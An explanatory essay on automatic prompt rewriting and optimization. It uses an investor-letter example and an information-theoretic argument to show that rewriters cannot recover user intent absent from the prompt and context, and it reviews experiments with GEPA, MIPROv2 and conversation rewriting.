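# Automatic Prompt Rewriting and the Limits of Delegating Human Preferences

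## What prompt rewriting does, and how a prompt can fall short

Prompt rewriting is the use of a language model to change a person's request before a model acts on it. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text; ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. The text a person types is the prompt. The model that changes the prompt is the prompt rewriter, and the model that receives the final prompt and does the task is the solver. The same model can do both jobs. Companies also use rewriters with solvers that generate images.

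Prompt rewriters exist because writing a good prompt takes work, and many people do it badly. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, whom Willison quotes in *The Articulation Barrier*, pointed out that chatbots require users to write articulate prose, which is a challenge for half the population of rich countries. People also ask vague questions because they lack the very knowledge they want from the model, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes*. And they leave out what seems obvious to them. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, give the example of someone who asks for code that retrieves the unique elements of a list but doesn't mention that the elements should keep their order.

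Suppose the founder of a small software company asks an AI assistant for "an update to our investors on the third quarter". The intent is what the founder wants from the letter, whether or not the prompt mentions it. The assistant may also have context, which is any information about the user and the task that it has access to besides the prompt, such as the company's accounts or last quarter's letter. A rewriter given only the prompt might turn it into a request for a professional email of about 400 words, with headings for revenue, product, hiring and cash, a confident tone and a word of thanks at the end. That is a much better prompt by the usual standards, but whether it better describes what the founder wants depends on facts that the original prompt doesn't contain.

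### Four kinds of rewriter

Rewriters differ in many technical ways, but the difference that matters most here is what they have to go on.

The simplest kind of rewriter sees only the prompt. It reads the prompt once, writes a new one and passes it on. OpenAI uses a general-purpose model to revise requests to its image tool automatically, and its documentation gives an example. The original prompt asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter. It also adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is warm and heartwarming, though the original asked for neither. Most people who want a picture of a cat hugging an otter would probably like these additions, but someone illustrating a textbook on animal behaviour would not. Developers can at least read the revised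 prompt afterwards. Microsoft, which offered the older image model DALL-E 3 on its Azure cloud service, also returned the revised prompt but gave customers no way to turn the rewriting off.

AI companies also offer one-pass rewriting on request. The prompt improver from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, rewrites a developer's prompt in four steps. It extracts any examples in the prompt, drafts a template with clearly marked sections, adds instructions for step-by-step reasoning, and updates the examples to show that reasoning. The developer can also supply complaints about earlier outputs, or sample inputs with ideal outputs. The process does not test whether the new prompt works better. The Decoder's 2024 news report on the tool's launch, *Anthropic adds Claude-powered prompt optimizer to its AI development console*, noted that it lacked automated testing against benchmarks. Anthropic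 also recommends the improver to customers who are switching from another company's model. This use is almost purely rewording, since the customer's aims stay the same and only the model changes.

A one-pass rewriter can be trained using scores. Chen and colleagues started with a model instructed only to make a question more understandable and return nothing else. For each training question, they sampled up to 100 rewrites, had a solver answer every one, and scored the answers with automatic criteria such as truthfulness. They then trained the rewriter to prefer rewrites that led to better answers than the original question did. In use, the trained rewriter receives one question and produces one rewrite, based on what tends to help a solver, without any additional information about the person asking.

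A prompt optimizer has two further things to go on, a metric and a set of examples. The metric is a rule that gives each output a score, usually between 0 and 1, such as the share of test cases that a program passes. Each example consists of an input *x* and whatever the metric needs in order to judge the output, *m*, such as the correct answer. The optimizer looks for the prompt *p* whose outputs score best on average over the set of examples *D*:

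$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,m) \in D} \mu\big(S_p(x),\, m\big)$$

Here *S_p(x)* is the solver's output on input *x* under prompt *p*, and *μ* is the metric. There are far too many possible prompts to solve this exactly, so optimizers work by trial. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) describes a loop general enough to cover several earlier methods. The optimizer proposes a prompt, the solver runs with it on a small batch of examples, the metric scores the outputs, and the optimizer uses the average score when choosing the next prompt. When the budget runs out, the optimizer returns the best-scoring prompt.

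MIPRO, a prompt optimizer, first runs training inputs through the system and keeps the runs that score above a threshold as worked examples. A second model then drafts candidate instructions, guided by summaries of the data and the system. Finally, a statistical model learns from small trial batches which combinations of instructions and worked examples tend to score well, and steers later trials toward them. DSPy, an open-source toolkit for building systems out of language models, distributes a version called MIPROv2 that follows the same plan.

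GEPA, which DSPy also distributes, makes more use of words. A bare score discards most of what an evaluation turns up: a compiler's error message explains why a program failed, and the zero that comes after it does not. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, therefore feed the explanations back to the model that writes the next prompt. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Split the examples into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the starting prompt on every validation example.
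2. Pick a prompt from the pool. For each validation example, GEPA finds the prompts that do best on it, discards any that another prompt dominates, and draws one at random, favouring prompts that lead on many examples. Always picking the overall leader can trap the search in a dead end.
3. Run the chosen prompt on a small batch from the feedback set, and collect the solver's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback.
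4. Give all of this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set; otherwise drop it.
6. Repeat until the budget of runs is gone, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

In one of the GEPA paper's tasks, a system has to search for documents twice to answer a question. The starting prompt was one line telling the model to use the question and a summary of the first document to produce a query. GEPA's rewritten prompt is about a page long. It includes the advice that if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the next query should target the region.

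The examples and the feedback added information that the first prompt lacked, but that information is about the task in general. Chen and colleagues distinguish task-level instructions, which stay fixed while the inputs change, from the single question that one person asks. A firm that sells investor-letter software could collect two hundred old letters, pay people to grade them and run GEPA on its standing instructions. The founder has one letter to write and no graded examples, and anyone who could supply a metric for that letter would already have worked out much of what they want from it.

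A third kind of rewriter draws on the user's history. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite prompts using the earlier conversation. The rewrites did better in longer conversations, which gave the models more information about the user's needs. The models also made plausible assumptions about what users wanted, and often needed to. People make similar inferences about each other. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who buys the household's milk every week and so doesn't need to ask which brand, and a friend who hears "let's meet at 7" from a late riser and assumes the evening. For the founder, last quarter's letter could settle the length, the tone and the layout of the figures, but it would offer little guidance on an event that had never happened before.

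The fourth kind of rewriting begins with questions to the user. OpenAI describes Deep Research, the ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, as a three-step process. First, a model asks the user about goals, preferences and constraints. Then a model combines the original prompt with the answers into a fuller prompt. The third step is the research itself. Developers who use the research models directly get neither the questions nor the rewrite, so OpenAI gives them sample instructions for building their own rewriter. These instructions are stricter than the cat and otter examples would suggest. The rewriter should include every preference the user has stated and should not invent details. If something essential is missing, the rewriter should note in the prompt that it is unspecified.

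Three of the four kinds are easy to find in products in 2026. OpenAI's image tool rewrites prompts for the company's newest image models, Deep Research asks the user questions before it rewrites, and DSPy offers developers both optimizers. Rewriting from history is harder to find as a separate step. The image tool comes close, since users can refer back to earlier pictures in the same conversation, but the direct evidence comes from experiments by Sarkar and colleagues. Rewriting in general is also becoming harder to see, because solvers now do some of it themselves. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and carry on. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while it continues with work that does not depend on the answer.

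### Five ways a prompt can fall short

How much these rewriters can help depends on what is wrong with the prompt. Suppose also that the founder's company starts its financial year in February, lost a large customer in September, and is running short of cash. The founder's nine-word prompt, or a small variation on it, can then fail in five ways.

| Shortfall | In the investor update | Test | Repair |
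|---|---|---|---|
| Poor phrasing | "q3 investor thing, numbers up top, no waffle, theyre busy" | Someone with only the prompt can restate it clearly, and the founder agrees that the restatement adds nothing | Rewording |
| Ambiguity | "Third quarter" can mean July to September or the company's own third quarter, August to October | The words allow two or more distinct readings | Context that rules out the wrong reading, or a question |
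| Underspecification | Nothing on whether to mention the customer who left | Under one reading, two incompatible letters fit every word, and the founder would accept one and reject the other | The missing requirement, from the founder or from context, or a default that happens to match it |
| Contradiction | "Tell them about the customer we lost. No bad news." | No possible letter meets all the stated requirements | The founder drops or loosens a requirement |
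| Unsettled preference | The founder has not decided how frank to be about cash | The founder cares about the matter but cannot answer a direct question about it | Time, thought, drafts to react to |

Poor phrasing is the only one of the five problems where the prompt already contains everything the solver needs. The founder's hurried note is badly written, but a competent assistant could work from it, and a rewriter could tidy it for a solver that would otherwise have trouble with it.

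Writers on the subject often treat ambiguity and underspecification as the same thing. Stoica and colleagues call the question "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" ambiguous for two reasons. Venice could be the one in Italy or the one near Los Angeles, and Paris could be in France or Texas. The question also does not specify whether the traveller will drive or fly. The place names are ambiguous in the strict sense, since each could refer to two places, but the means of transport is missing. The difference matters in practice because a rewriter can list the possible meanings of a word by examining it, but has no comparable way to list everything a prompt leaves out.

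Stoica and colleagues propose a method that catches some of both by running the solver several times and comparing the results. If a user asks for a program that counts how often the word "The" occurs in a file, a model may produce some versions that also count "the" and some that do not. Showing the user the difference exposes the gap. The method gives false alarms, as they acknowledge. For example, a request for the fastest route between two towns may have two correct answers that take the same time. The method can also miss a gap if the solver makes the same choice on every run.

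*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification much as the table does. An underspecified prompt omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The paper's running example is a prompt for a travel adviser that specifies a friendly tone, rules out handling bookings and asks the model to clarify vague preferences, but doesn't mention visas. A traveller could be given a plan for a week in China and then be refused entry for lack of a visa. Such omissions are hard to notice in testing, partly because some requirements apply only under certain conditions, so a developer who tests the adviser only on domestic trips won't see the visa problem.

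The word "essential" matters in that definition because every prompt leaves out almost everything. The founder's request doesn't specify whether the letter should write "Q3" or "third quarter", whether the greeting should end in a comma, or which of two equally good charts should come first. We can sort such gaps by swapping one choice for another and asking whether the founder would object. If not, either choice will do, and specifying it would waste time. If the founder would object, the gap is underspecification, even if the solver's default happens to be right. Repeated tasks complicate this test a little because, as Yang and colleagues point out, developers who have no view on some behaviour may still want it to be the same every time. The founder may not care which definition of revenue growth the letter uses, as long as it matches last quarter's, because the investors will compare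 the two letters.

The prompt omits both the comma and the lost customer, and nothing in the text marks one omission as more important. In practice the model fills both gaps and continues. Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering*, observe that the defaults a model picks are often reasonable but are still the model's choices and not the user's. They add that knowing which gaps matter is a form of expertise that inexperienced users tend to lack.

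A hard request can be mistaken for a contradictory one. Yang and colleagues found that solvers meet fewer of the stated requirements as the list grows longer, so a failed attempt does not prove that the requirements clash. They clash only if no possible letter could meet them all, including letters that this solver could not write. "Cover the whole quarter in 150 words" is difficult but possible, whereas no letter can follow both instructions in the table unless the founder means something unusual by "bad news".

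An unsettled preference is easy to confuse with indifference, because the user has no answer ready in either case. An indifferent founder would accept either version of the letter, but an undecided one might reject both, or approve a frank paragraph about cash and delete it hours later. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style, which they call inherently ambiguous. They note that the user might not know what a good poem looks like before seeing one. In that case, rewording the request would not help, because the user has not yet formed the preference it would need to express.

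A rewriter can run some of these tests on its own. A careful reader can tell from the text that "third quarter" has two readings, or that no letter could satisfy both of two instructions. The tests for underspecification and for an unsettled preference depend on how the founder would react, so a rewriter has to ask the founder or predict the reaction.

### The claim and its denial

Some people expect that a good enough rewriter, or the same ability inside the solver, will make it almost entirely unnecessary for users to specify clearly what they want. The consultancy PwC comes close to this view. It says the prompt no longer has to carry all the necessary information and can just point the model in the right direction, because models increasingly infer what people are trying to do and fill in missing details with appropriate defaults. OpenAI's advice to users has moved somewhat in the same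 direction. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the outcome and leave the method to the model. The Decoder summarized a later OpenAI guide for ordinary users as advising them to start small, say what they want, and add rules only where they need them.

A careful defender of the claim doesn't need to assume that a model can read minds. A model that writes better than most of its users should have little trouble with wording. For many of the details a prompt leaves out, any choice would do or nearly everyone wants the same thing, and a model that has learned from many investor letters may know what belongs in one better than a first-time founder does. Much of the remaining information is in the company's files. The founder can catch any remaining mistakes in the draft, which is easier than foreseeing them. It is also fair to compare rewritten prompts with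 the ones people actually write. Even a founder who spent an hour on a prompt would forget things, so a rewriter could leave gaps and still do better. A more intelligent model should be better at nearly all of this.

The claim that no specification is needed is meaningful only if answers to the rewriter's questions count as specification. Suppose the rewriter asks whether to mention the lost customer, and the founder says yes. The founder has then specified that requirement, though late and in one word. If this still counts as "no specification needed", the claim becomes almost impossible to refute and is reduced to a point about who speaks first. The same problem arises when the founder corrects a draft, which weakens the defender's appeal to such corrections.

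Someone can doubt that a rewriter could work out everything a user wants and still trust models with a great deal. In *From Prompt Engineering to Intent Engineering*, Miessler argues that people should stop telling strong models how to do things, because the models' own methods will increasingly be better, but that somebody still has to describe the outcome they want. The strongest version of this view is that a rewriter has only the prompt, the context and its general knowledge to work from, and some of what a user wants is in none of them. Two founders could type the same nine words, with similar files as context, and want different letters. A more intelligent rewriter would guess better about founders in general but could still be wrong about a particular one. If that founder's wants conflict or have not yet formed, there is no settled answer for even a perfect guesser to find.

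Richter and colleagues hold that prompt optimizers can pick up assumptions that recur across a task but remain limited by how complete the user's own query is. Their experimental design reflects this view. To have a model write well-specified prompts in place of a human user, they gave it the reference answer to each problem as a stand-in for what a real user would know and the model did not.

In *I Finally Understand Why LLMs Suck at Writing Prompts*, Caulfield describes looking for films with a certain kind of mystery plot. A language model expanded his description into an impressive-looking prompt that required the people gathered at the scene to confront, investigate or solve the mystery themselves. That requirement ruled out dozens of films in which a detective turns up after the murder and the others are merely suspects. He did like another addition, which required the mystery to drive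 the plot. This is one person's anecdote, and a stronger model might have avoided that particular mistake. Still, both additions were written in the same confident prose, and Caulfield could tell the good one from the bad one because he already knew which films he had in mind.

Both sides can find support in OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2. Its sample prompts tell the model to keep going and not hand routine decisions back to the user, but to stop when the user needs to resolve a decision or before doing anything irreversible. The company also advises developers to specify which decisions need the user's input. Emailing the investor update to every shareholder is irreversible, unlike drafting it. Both sides agree that a model can write the draft, but they disagree about how much of an ordinary request resembles the question of the lost customer. That question matters to the founder, can't be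 answered from any file, and might be decided differently by another founder who wrote the same nine words.

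## Why a rewriter cannot add information about the user

A rewriter cannot tell apart two founders with the same prompt and the same files. Anyone who expects a sufficiently intelligent rewriter to do so has to reject some step in the reasoning. Let *P* be the founder's prompt, *C* the context, *P′* the rewritten prompt and *W* the intent.

1. *W* has a definite value: there is a fact about what the founder wants from the letter.
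2. The rewriter produces *P′* from *P* and *C*. It can also draw on general knowledge and on chance, but on nothing else that depends on what this founder wants.
3. *P* and *C* do not settle *W*.
4. Processing *P* and *C* cannot create information about *W* that they lack.

So *P′* does not settle *W* either. (The first premise fails when a user's wants conflict or have not yet formed, but that is no help to the rewriter.)

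The closest published version of this argument is in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which treats a message as a lossy compression of the intent behind it. Many different intents produce the same message, so when a user leaves out a requirement, that information is missing from what the model receives. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) makes the point without mathematics. It says that automatic rewriters can reformulate, expand and reorder a request, but "cannot supply a constraint the user never stated".

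### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the possible values *w* of the intent have probabilities *p(w)*, the total uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H(W) = -\sum_{w} p(w) \log_2 p(w)$$

The mutual information between *W* and something else, *X*, is the average amount by which learning *X* reduces that uncertainty:

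$$I(W;X) = H(W) - H(W \mid X)$$

It is zero if *X* has no bearing on *W*, and equals *H(W)* if *X* settles the matter completely.

Suppose founders split evenly on whether the letter should open with the quarter's results or its problems, which is one bit of uncertainty. Among founders whose prompt and files look like this one's, 70% want results first, which leaves 0.88 bits. The prompt and files have therefore removed 0.12 bits. The mutual information is the average of such reductions over all possible prompts and files.

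The data processing inequality puts a ceiling on what the rewritten prompt can contain:

$$I(W;P') \le I(W;P,C)$$

The informal reason is that anyone who had the prompt and the context could run the rewriter themselves, so its output can't be worth more to them than what they already have. The proof takes the information that all three items carry about *W* and splits it in two ways:

$$I(W;P,C,P') = I(W;P,C) + I(W;P' \mid P,C) = I(W;P') + I(W;P,C \mid P')$$

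The vertical bar means "once you know". *I(W; P′ | P, C)* is zero because once you know the prompt and the context, anything still unknown in the rewritten prompt is either general knowledge or chance. The last term, *I(W; P, C | P′)*, cannot be negative, so removing both terms leaves the inequality.

The ceiling depends on the context as well as the prompt. A rewriter that copies the layout of last quarter's letter into the new prompt gives useful information to a solver that never saw the letter, but that information was already in the files. If the founder answers a clarifying question, the answer becomes part of *C* and the ceiling rises.

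### The investor letter in numbers

With 70% of such founders wanting results first and 30% wanting problems first, the missing information is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

The best policy is to guess "results first" every time, which is right for 70% of founders. Varying the guess to match the odds would be right for only 58%. A more intelligent guesser cannot beat 70%, because that figure already assumes the guesser has used all the relevant information in the prompt and files.

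The data processing inequality limits information, measured in bits, so limiting the share of correct guesses takes a separate proof. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that when there are two possible answers, the best possible guesser working from processed data makes at least as many errors as the best one working from the original data.

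A letter usually involves several such choices. If each has the same 70/30 odds and they are independent of one another, the chance of guessing all of them falls quickly:

| Open choices | Missing information | All guesses right | All right after one truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 bits | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.64 bits | 34% | 49% |
| 10 | 8.81 bits | 3% | 4% |

If each truthful answer settles only one choice, the founder would have to answer eight questions about the ten open choices before the chance of a completely right letter reached about half. This is a harsh standard, since even without any answers the guesser gets seven of the ten right on average, and the founder may be happy to fix the other three. The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent, which is doubtful. A founder who wants problems first probably wants frankness about cash too, so one answer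 could settle several choices. If all ten always went together, one guess would get them all right 70% of the time.

The argument proves that, averaged over users, the uncertainty that remains after any rewriting is at least *H(W | P, C)*, the uncertainty that the prompt and context leave. This holds however intelligent the rewriter is. A rewriter can still guess right about a particular founder, and often will.

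The argument doesn't give the size of *H(W | P, C)*, which has to be measured. The 70% used here is invented. If each choice had a 99% chance of being right, the same proof would hold, but ten choices would all be right about 90% of the time and hardly anyone would mind. A human reader may also overestimate the uncertainty, because a more capable model might notice clues in the files that people miss. How close real solvers come to the best possible guess, and how much harm a wrong guess does, also have to be measured.

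### How much a request leaves open

A language model knows a great deal about founders and investor letters, and it is natural to object that this knowledge is itself information about the user. It is information about users in general, and the argument already allows for it: it is where the 70% comes from. (If the model's training data happened to include this founder's own published letters, those would count as context.)

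A large survey experiment shows how accurate guesses based on the odds alone can be. In 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer questions in place of particular people, then asked those people the same questions. They scored each of the model's answers by how close it was to the person's own, so a 6 in place of a 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

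| What the model had to go on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 |
| General knowledge only | 0.734 |
| Plus 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Plus the person's answers to over 500 earlier questions | 0.748 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from general knowledge. Even with the 500 answers, the correlation between the model's answers and people's own averaged only 0.20. The model was fairly good at predicting how people tend to answer but poor at predicting which person would give which answer. These scores can't show whether the earlier answers lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

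On many matters the odds are much better than 70/30, because people agree. Yang and colleagues removed requirements from prompts and checked whether solvers met them anyway. On average, solvers met 41.1% of the unstated requirements with at least 98% accuracy. The share was 65.2% for requirements that developers had written into existing prompts, so developers had often spelled out things the solver would have done by default. But the share was only 22.9% for requirements that apply under particular conditions, which are much harder to guess than a general requirement such as "Put a summary at the top".

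Agreement is weaker on matters of taste. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous responses to their own prompt. They used these votes to build a statistical model of how users' tastes vary, then simulated picking the best of ten language models' responses for each user and prompt. They compared this with always using the single best model, so a useless method would win half the time.

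Picking responses based on the prompt alone won 54% of simulated comparisons, and picking them based on both the prompt and the user's tastes won 65%. Knowing the user accounted for 69% of the total gain in estimated satisfaction. When Fradkin and colleagues also described the user's tastes in an instruction placed before the prompt, the language model's responses beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time. Adding that instruction is a form of prompt rewriting, but it worked because the simulation already had the user's tastes, which a real rewriter would first have to obtain.

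A rewriter can sometimes get the missing information from the context. If the founder's last four letters all opened with results, the chance that this one should too might be 95% instead of 70%. The missing information would drop from 0.88 bits to 0.29, and if the files were as helpful about every other choice, a guesser would get three choices all right 86% of the time and ten choices 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues make this argument more generally, describing a user's history as the key to the compressed message. They assume that history greatly reduces the uncertainty, but mathematics guarantees only that history can't increase it on average. Still, Sankar and colleagues go too far when they say that a system which fills such gaps by inference is "hallucinating requirements", because following four consistent letters is sensible even though it will sometimes be wrong.

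Finally, if the founder would accept either version of a choice, that choice is not part of *W* and adds nothing to the missing bits. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of missing details by deleting them. The study removed one or two details at a time from 13 office tasks set in a simulated software company, making 233 incomplete versions, and had AI agents attempt each version several times. The agents always failed in 146 versions and had mixed results in 54. In 15, they always succeeded without the missing details.

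The other 18 versions had become different tasks. For example, deleting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear, complete request for the wrong set of users, and nobody could tell from the wording that anything was missing. The low share of harmless deletions doesn't apply to ordinary prompts, because Pu and colleagues preferred to delete details that looked important and hard to guess.

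### Why rewriting helps anyway

Rewriting can improve a result even though it can't add information beyond what the prompt and context contain. This is because the inequality measures what an ideal reader could extract, and a solver may extract less.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the standard theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To someone who can't decrypt them, they are useless. The paper therefore defines information relative to a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The uncertainty *H_V(W | X)* is the lowest average surprise that any method in *V* achieves after seeing *X*, where surprise is the negative logarithm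 of the probability that the method gave to the truth. Usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty:

$$I_V(X \to W) = H_V(W) - H_V(W \mid X)$$

Decrypting the messages raises their usable information from almost nothing to a great deal, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. If *V* contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

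The two ideas fit together. A limited solver is at least as uncertain as an ideal one that reads the same prompt, and an ideal one is at least as uncertain about *W* after reading *P′* as after reading *P* and *C*:

$$H_V(W \mid P') \ge H(W \mid P') \ge H(W \mid P,C)$$

In the founder's case, good rewriting can reduce a weak solver's uncertainty about the letter's opening towards 0.88 bits, but no lower.

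Turgeman and Tirer show that preprocessing can help even strong systems. They study a program that learns from examples to sort noisy data into two classes and that, with unlimited examples, would become as accurate as the data allow. They prove that with any finite number of examples, some form of preprocessing reduces its errors. The preprocessing in their proof removes irrelevant variation and keeps what distinguishes the classes. An editor does something similar when cutting a rambling note down to its instructions.

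A rewriter can work out what follows from its inputs, but calculating for longer won't reveal a preference that doesn't follow from them. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that computation creates information for an observer with limited computing power. They discuss AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games from the rules alone, without any human games to learn from. The rules already determine which moves are good, and AlphaZero only had to work them out. A rewriter could likewise work out from the accounts that the company will run out of cash in March, which would be news to the solver and perhaps to the founder. But the accounts don't determine whether the founder wants the investors to read that in this letter.

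Solvers can make poor use of the information they are given in long conversations. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into small pieces. Solvers that received all the pieces in one prompt performed 95.1% as well as with the original instructions, on average across 15 models. When a simulated user revealed the same pieces one message at a time, performance fell by 39%. The solvers tended to guess at the missing details early and then stick to their guesses.

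Newer models have the same problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.73% when the whole task came in one message and 55.43% when it was spread over several. Even within one message, adding a proposed change and then rejecting it lowered accuracy to 84.21%. A founder who writes "maybe two pages, no, keep it to one" has stated the requirement in full, so a rewriter could help by deleting the rejected idea, without knowing anything more about the founder.

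Liu and colleagues tested a rewriter that turned each conversation of this kind into a single request, using rules such as collecting every number the user had given and ignoring the assistant's replies. With GPT-5.2 as the solver, the score rose from 48.5 to 72.6, compared with 92.7 for the complete original prompt. They attribute the low starting score to information missing from the conversation, but the simulated users in this test supply every detail before the end. The improvement is therefore evidence that rewriting makes information usable, though the test can't show what happens when the information is absent.

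An experiment with simple repetition supports this reading. Laban and Hayashi tried ending the conversation with a message that restated everything the user had said, without interpreting it. On GPT-4o-mini, a solver that both teams tested, repetition recovered 44% of the lost performance and the rewriter recovered 61%. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues' rewriter had two advantages over repetition. It also put the details into a more logical order, and the solver received only the new request, without the earlier wrong answers.

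### One intent or any intent

Missing information may not lower a test score if the scoring accepts any reasonable answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) show this in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* by scoring the same answers in two ways. They mainly study belief-augmented generation, in which a model samples several answers of its own and reads them before deciding whether to answer, ask a question or decline. For comparison, they also had models answer directly.

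The test used 1,832 real Google searches, 58.5% of which are ambiguous, with three readings on average. For example, the question "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has one answer for the recording (Merry Clayton) and another for the tour (Lisa Fischer). Under "any intent" scoring, either answer counts as correct. Under "one intent" scoring, the test picks one reading at random as the user's meaning, and only its answer counts.

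| Model, answering directly | Any intent | One intent | One intent, with the reading stated in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.6% | 59.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.4% | 40.1% | 42.8% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, the gap between the two scores is 16.5 points. The scores can differ only on the ambiguous questions, where the gap is about 28 points. In those cases, the model's answer was right under some reading of the question, but not the one the test user intended. A prompt optimizer that maximized the "any intent" score would not score higher by finding out which reading the user intended.

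The gap between "any intent" and "one intent" scores overstates the effect of the missing information, because "any intent" scoring also gives a model several chances to be right. Stating the intended meaning in the question is a more direct test. Doing so raised Gemini's "one intent" score by 9.6 points but Qwen's by only 2.7, mainly because Qwen often couldn't answer the clarified question correctly either.

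The readings are somewhat artificial, since nobody could recover what the original searchers had meant. The possible answers came from Wikipedia, and a clarified question was written for each. Real searchers probably want the obvious reading more often than a random draw would suggest. If so, a good guess would serve them better than the "one intent" scores imply.

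## Experiments on rewriting without the missing information

Some of the best results for prompt rewriting come from real conversations that had gone badly. Sarkar and colleagues took about 4,900 conversations in which the user had shown dissatisfaction, all from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with chatbots. A language model rewrote the prompt that had led to the disappointing reply, using the earlier conversation but not the user's complaint, and a solver answered the new version. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then judged whether the new reply served the user better than the original.

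With GPT-4o as both rewriter and solver, the new reply won 79.6% of the time and lost 19.1%. Technology questions benefited most (86.8% wins) and writing tasks least (73.3%), perhaps because writing is more a matter of taste. GPT-4o's win rate was modestly higher in longer conversations, at 78.3% with fewer than five turns and 83.0% with more. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 68.2% to 81.2%. Of the five models, only the smallest did worse in longer conversations.

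These win rates probably exaggerate what the rewriting achieved. The study did not have the new solver answer the original prompts, so a better reply could come from a better prompt or just from a better solver. The solver clearly mattered, since the new replies won only 36.5% of the time when Llama-3-8B, a small model, both rewrote and answered the prompts, but 58.9% when GPT-4o answered its rewrites.

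The judge is another weak point. It evaluated each reply alongside the prompt that produced it, which may favour replies to fuller prompts, and it had no information about the user that the rewriter lacked. If a rewriter wrongly assumed that our founder wanted the results first, a judge with the same files might well make the same mistake and count the letter as a win.

Five of the paper's authors compared the replies themselves in 100 of the conversations. They were much less sure than GPT-4o, scoring 23% of the pairs as ties, while GPT-4o scored none that way. On the other pairs, their verdicts agreed moderately well with GPT-4o's (0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

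They also checked what the rewriter had added and found assumptions about the user in 74 of the 100 conversations. They rated these assumptions very plausible in 65% of those cases, but there was no clear connection between how plausible an assumption was and whether the new reply won. For example, one winning reply was based on the assumption that the user wanted a step-by-step guide, and one losing reply on the assumption that the user had Excel 2016. Many people who ask for help would welcome a step-by-step guide, but a plausible guess about which version of Excel someone has can easily be wrong.

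Of the rewrites, 74% clearly kept the user's intent, 21% kept it somewhat, and 5% did worse. Among software prompts, the rewrites that drifted from the intent were often meant to make the request more specific or spell out its goal. Most rewrites that kept the intent only improved the structure and cut unnecessary words. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that early in a conversation, a model should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing.

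### Questions with the facts removed

WildChat users often leave clues in the conversation. Richter and colleagues tested what happens when there are none, using four sets of incomplete questions: multiple-choice mathematics questions, arithmetic word problems, medical cases and programming tasks. They used scores on complete versions of the same questions as an upper reference point. They ran the optimizers MIPROv2 and GEPA, which could use training questions with known answers.

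For comparison, the model that simulated a human user wrote fuller prompts while it could see the reference answers. In one version it had no special guidance, and in the other it followed a guideline on what to include, which GEPA had developed for that type of task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, solved the tasks.

| Prompt | Mathematics | Word problems | Medical cases | Programming |
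|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete question | 24.8 | 1.1 | 87.7 | 33.9 |
| After MIPROv2 | 45.5 | 4.2 | 86.4 | 37.8 |
| After GEPA | 42.6 | 1.2 | 87.9 | 34.1 |
| Simulated writer, no guideline | 54.6 | 8.9 | 74.9 | 49.7 |
| Simulated writer with guideline | 89.1 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 87.6 |
| Complete question | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 77.0 |

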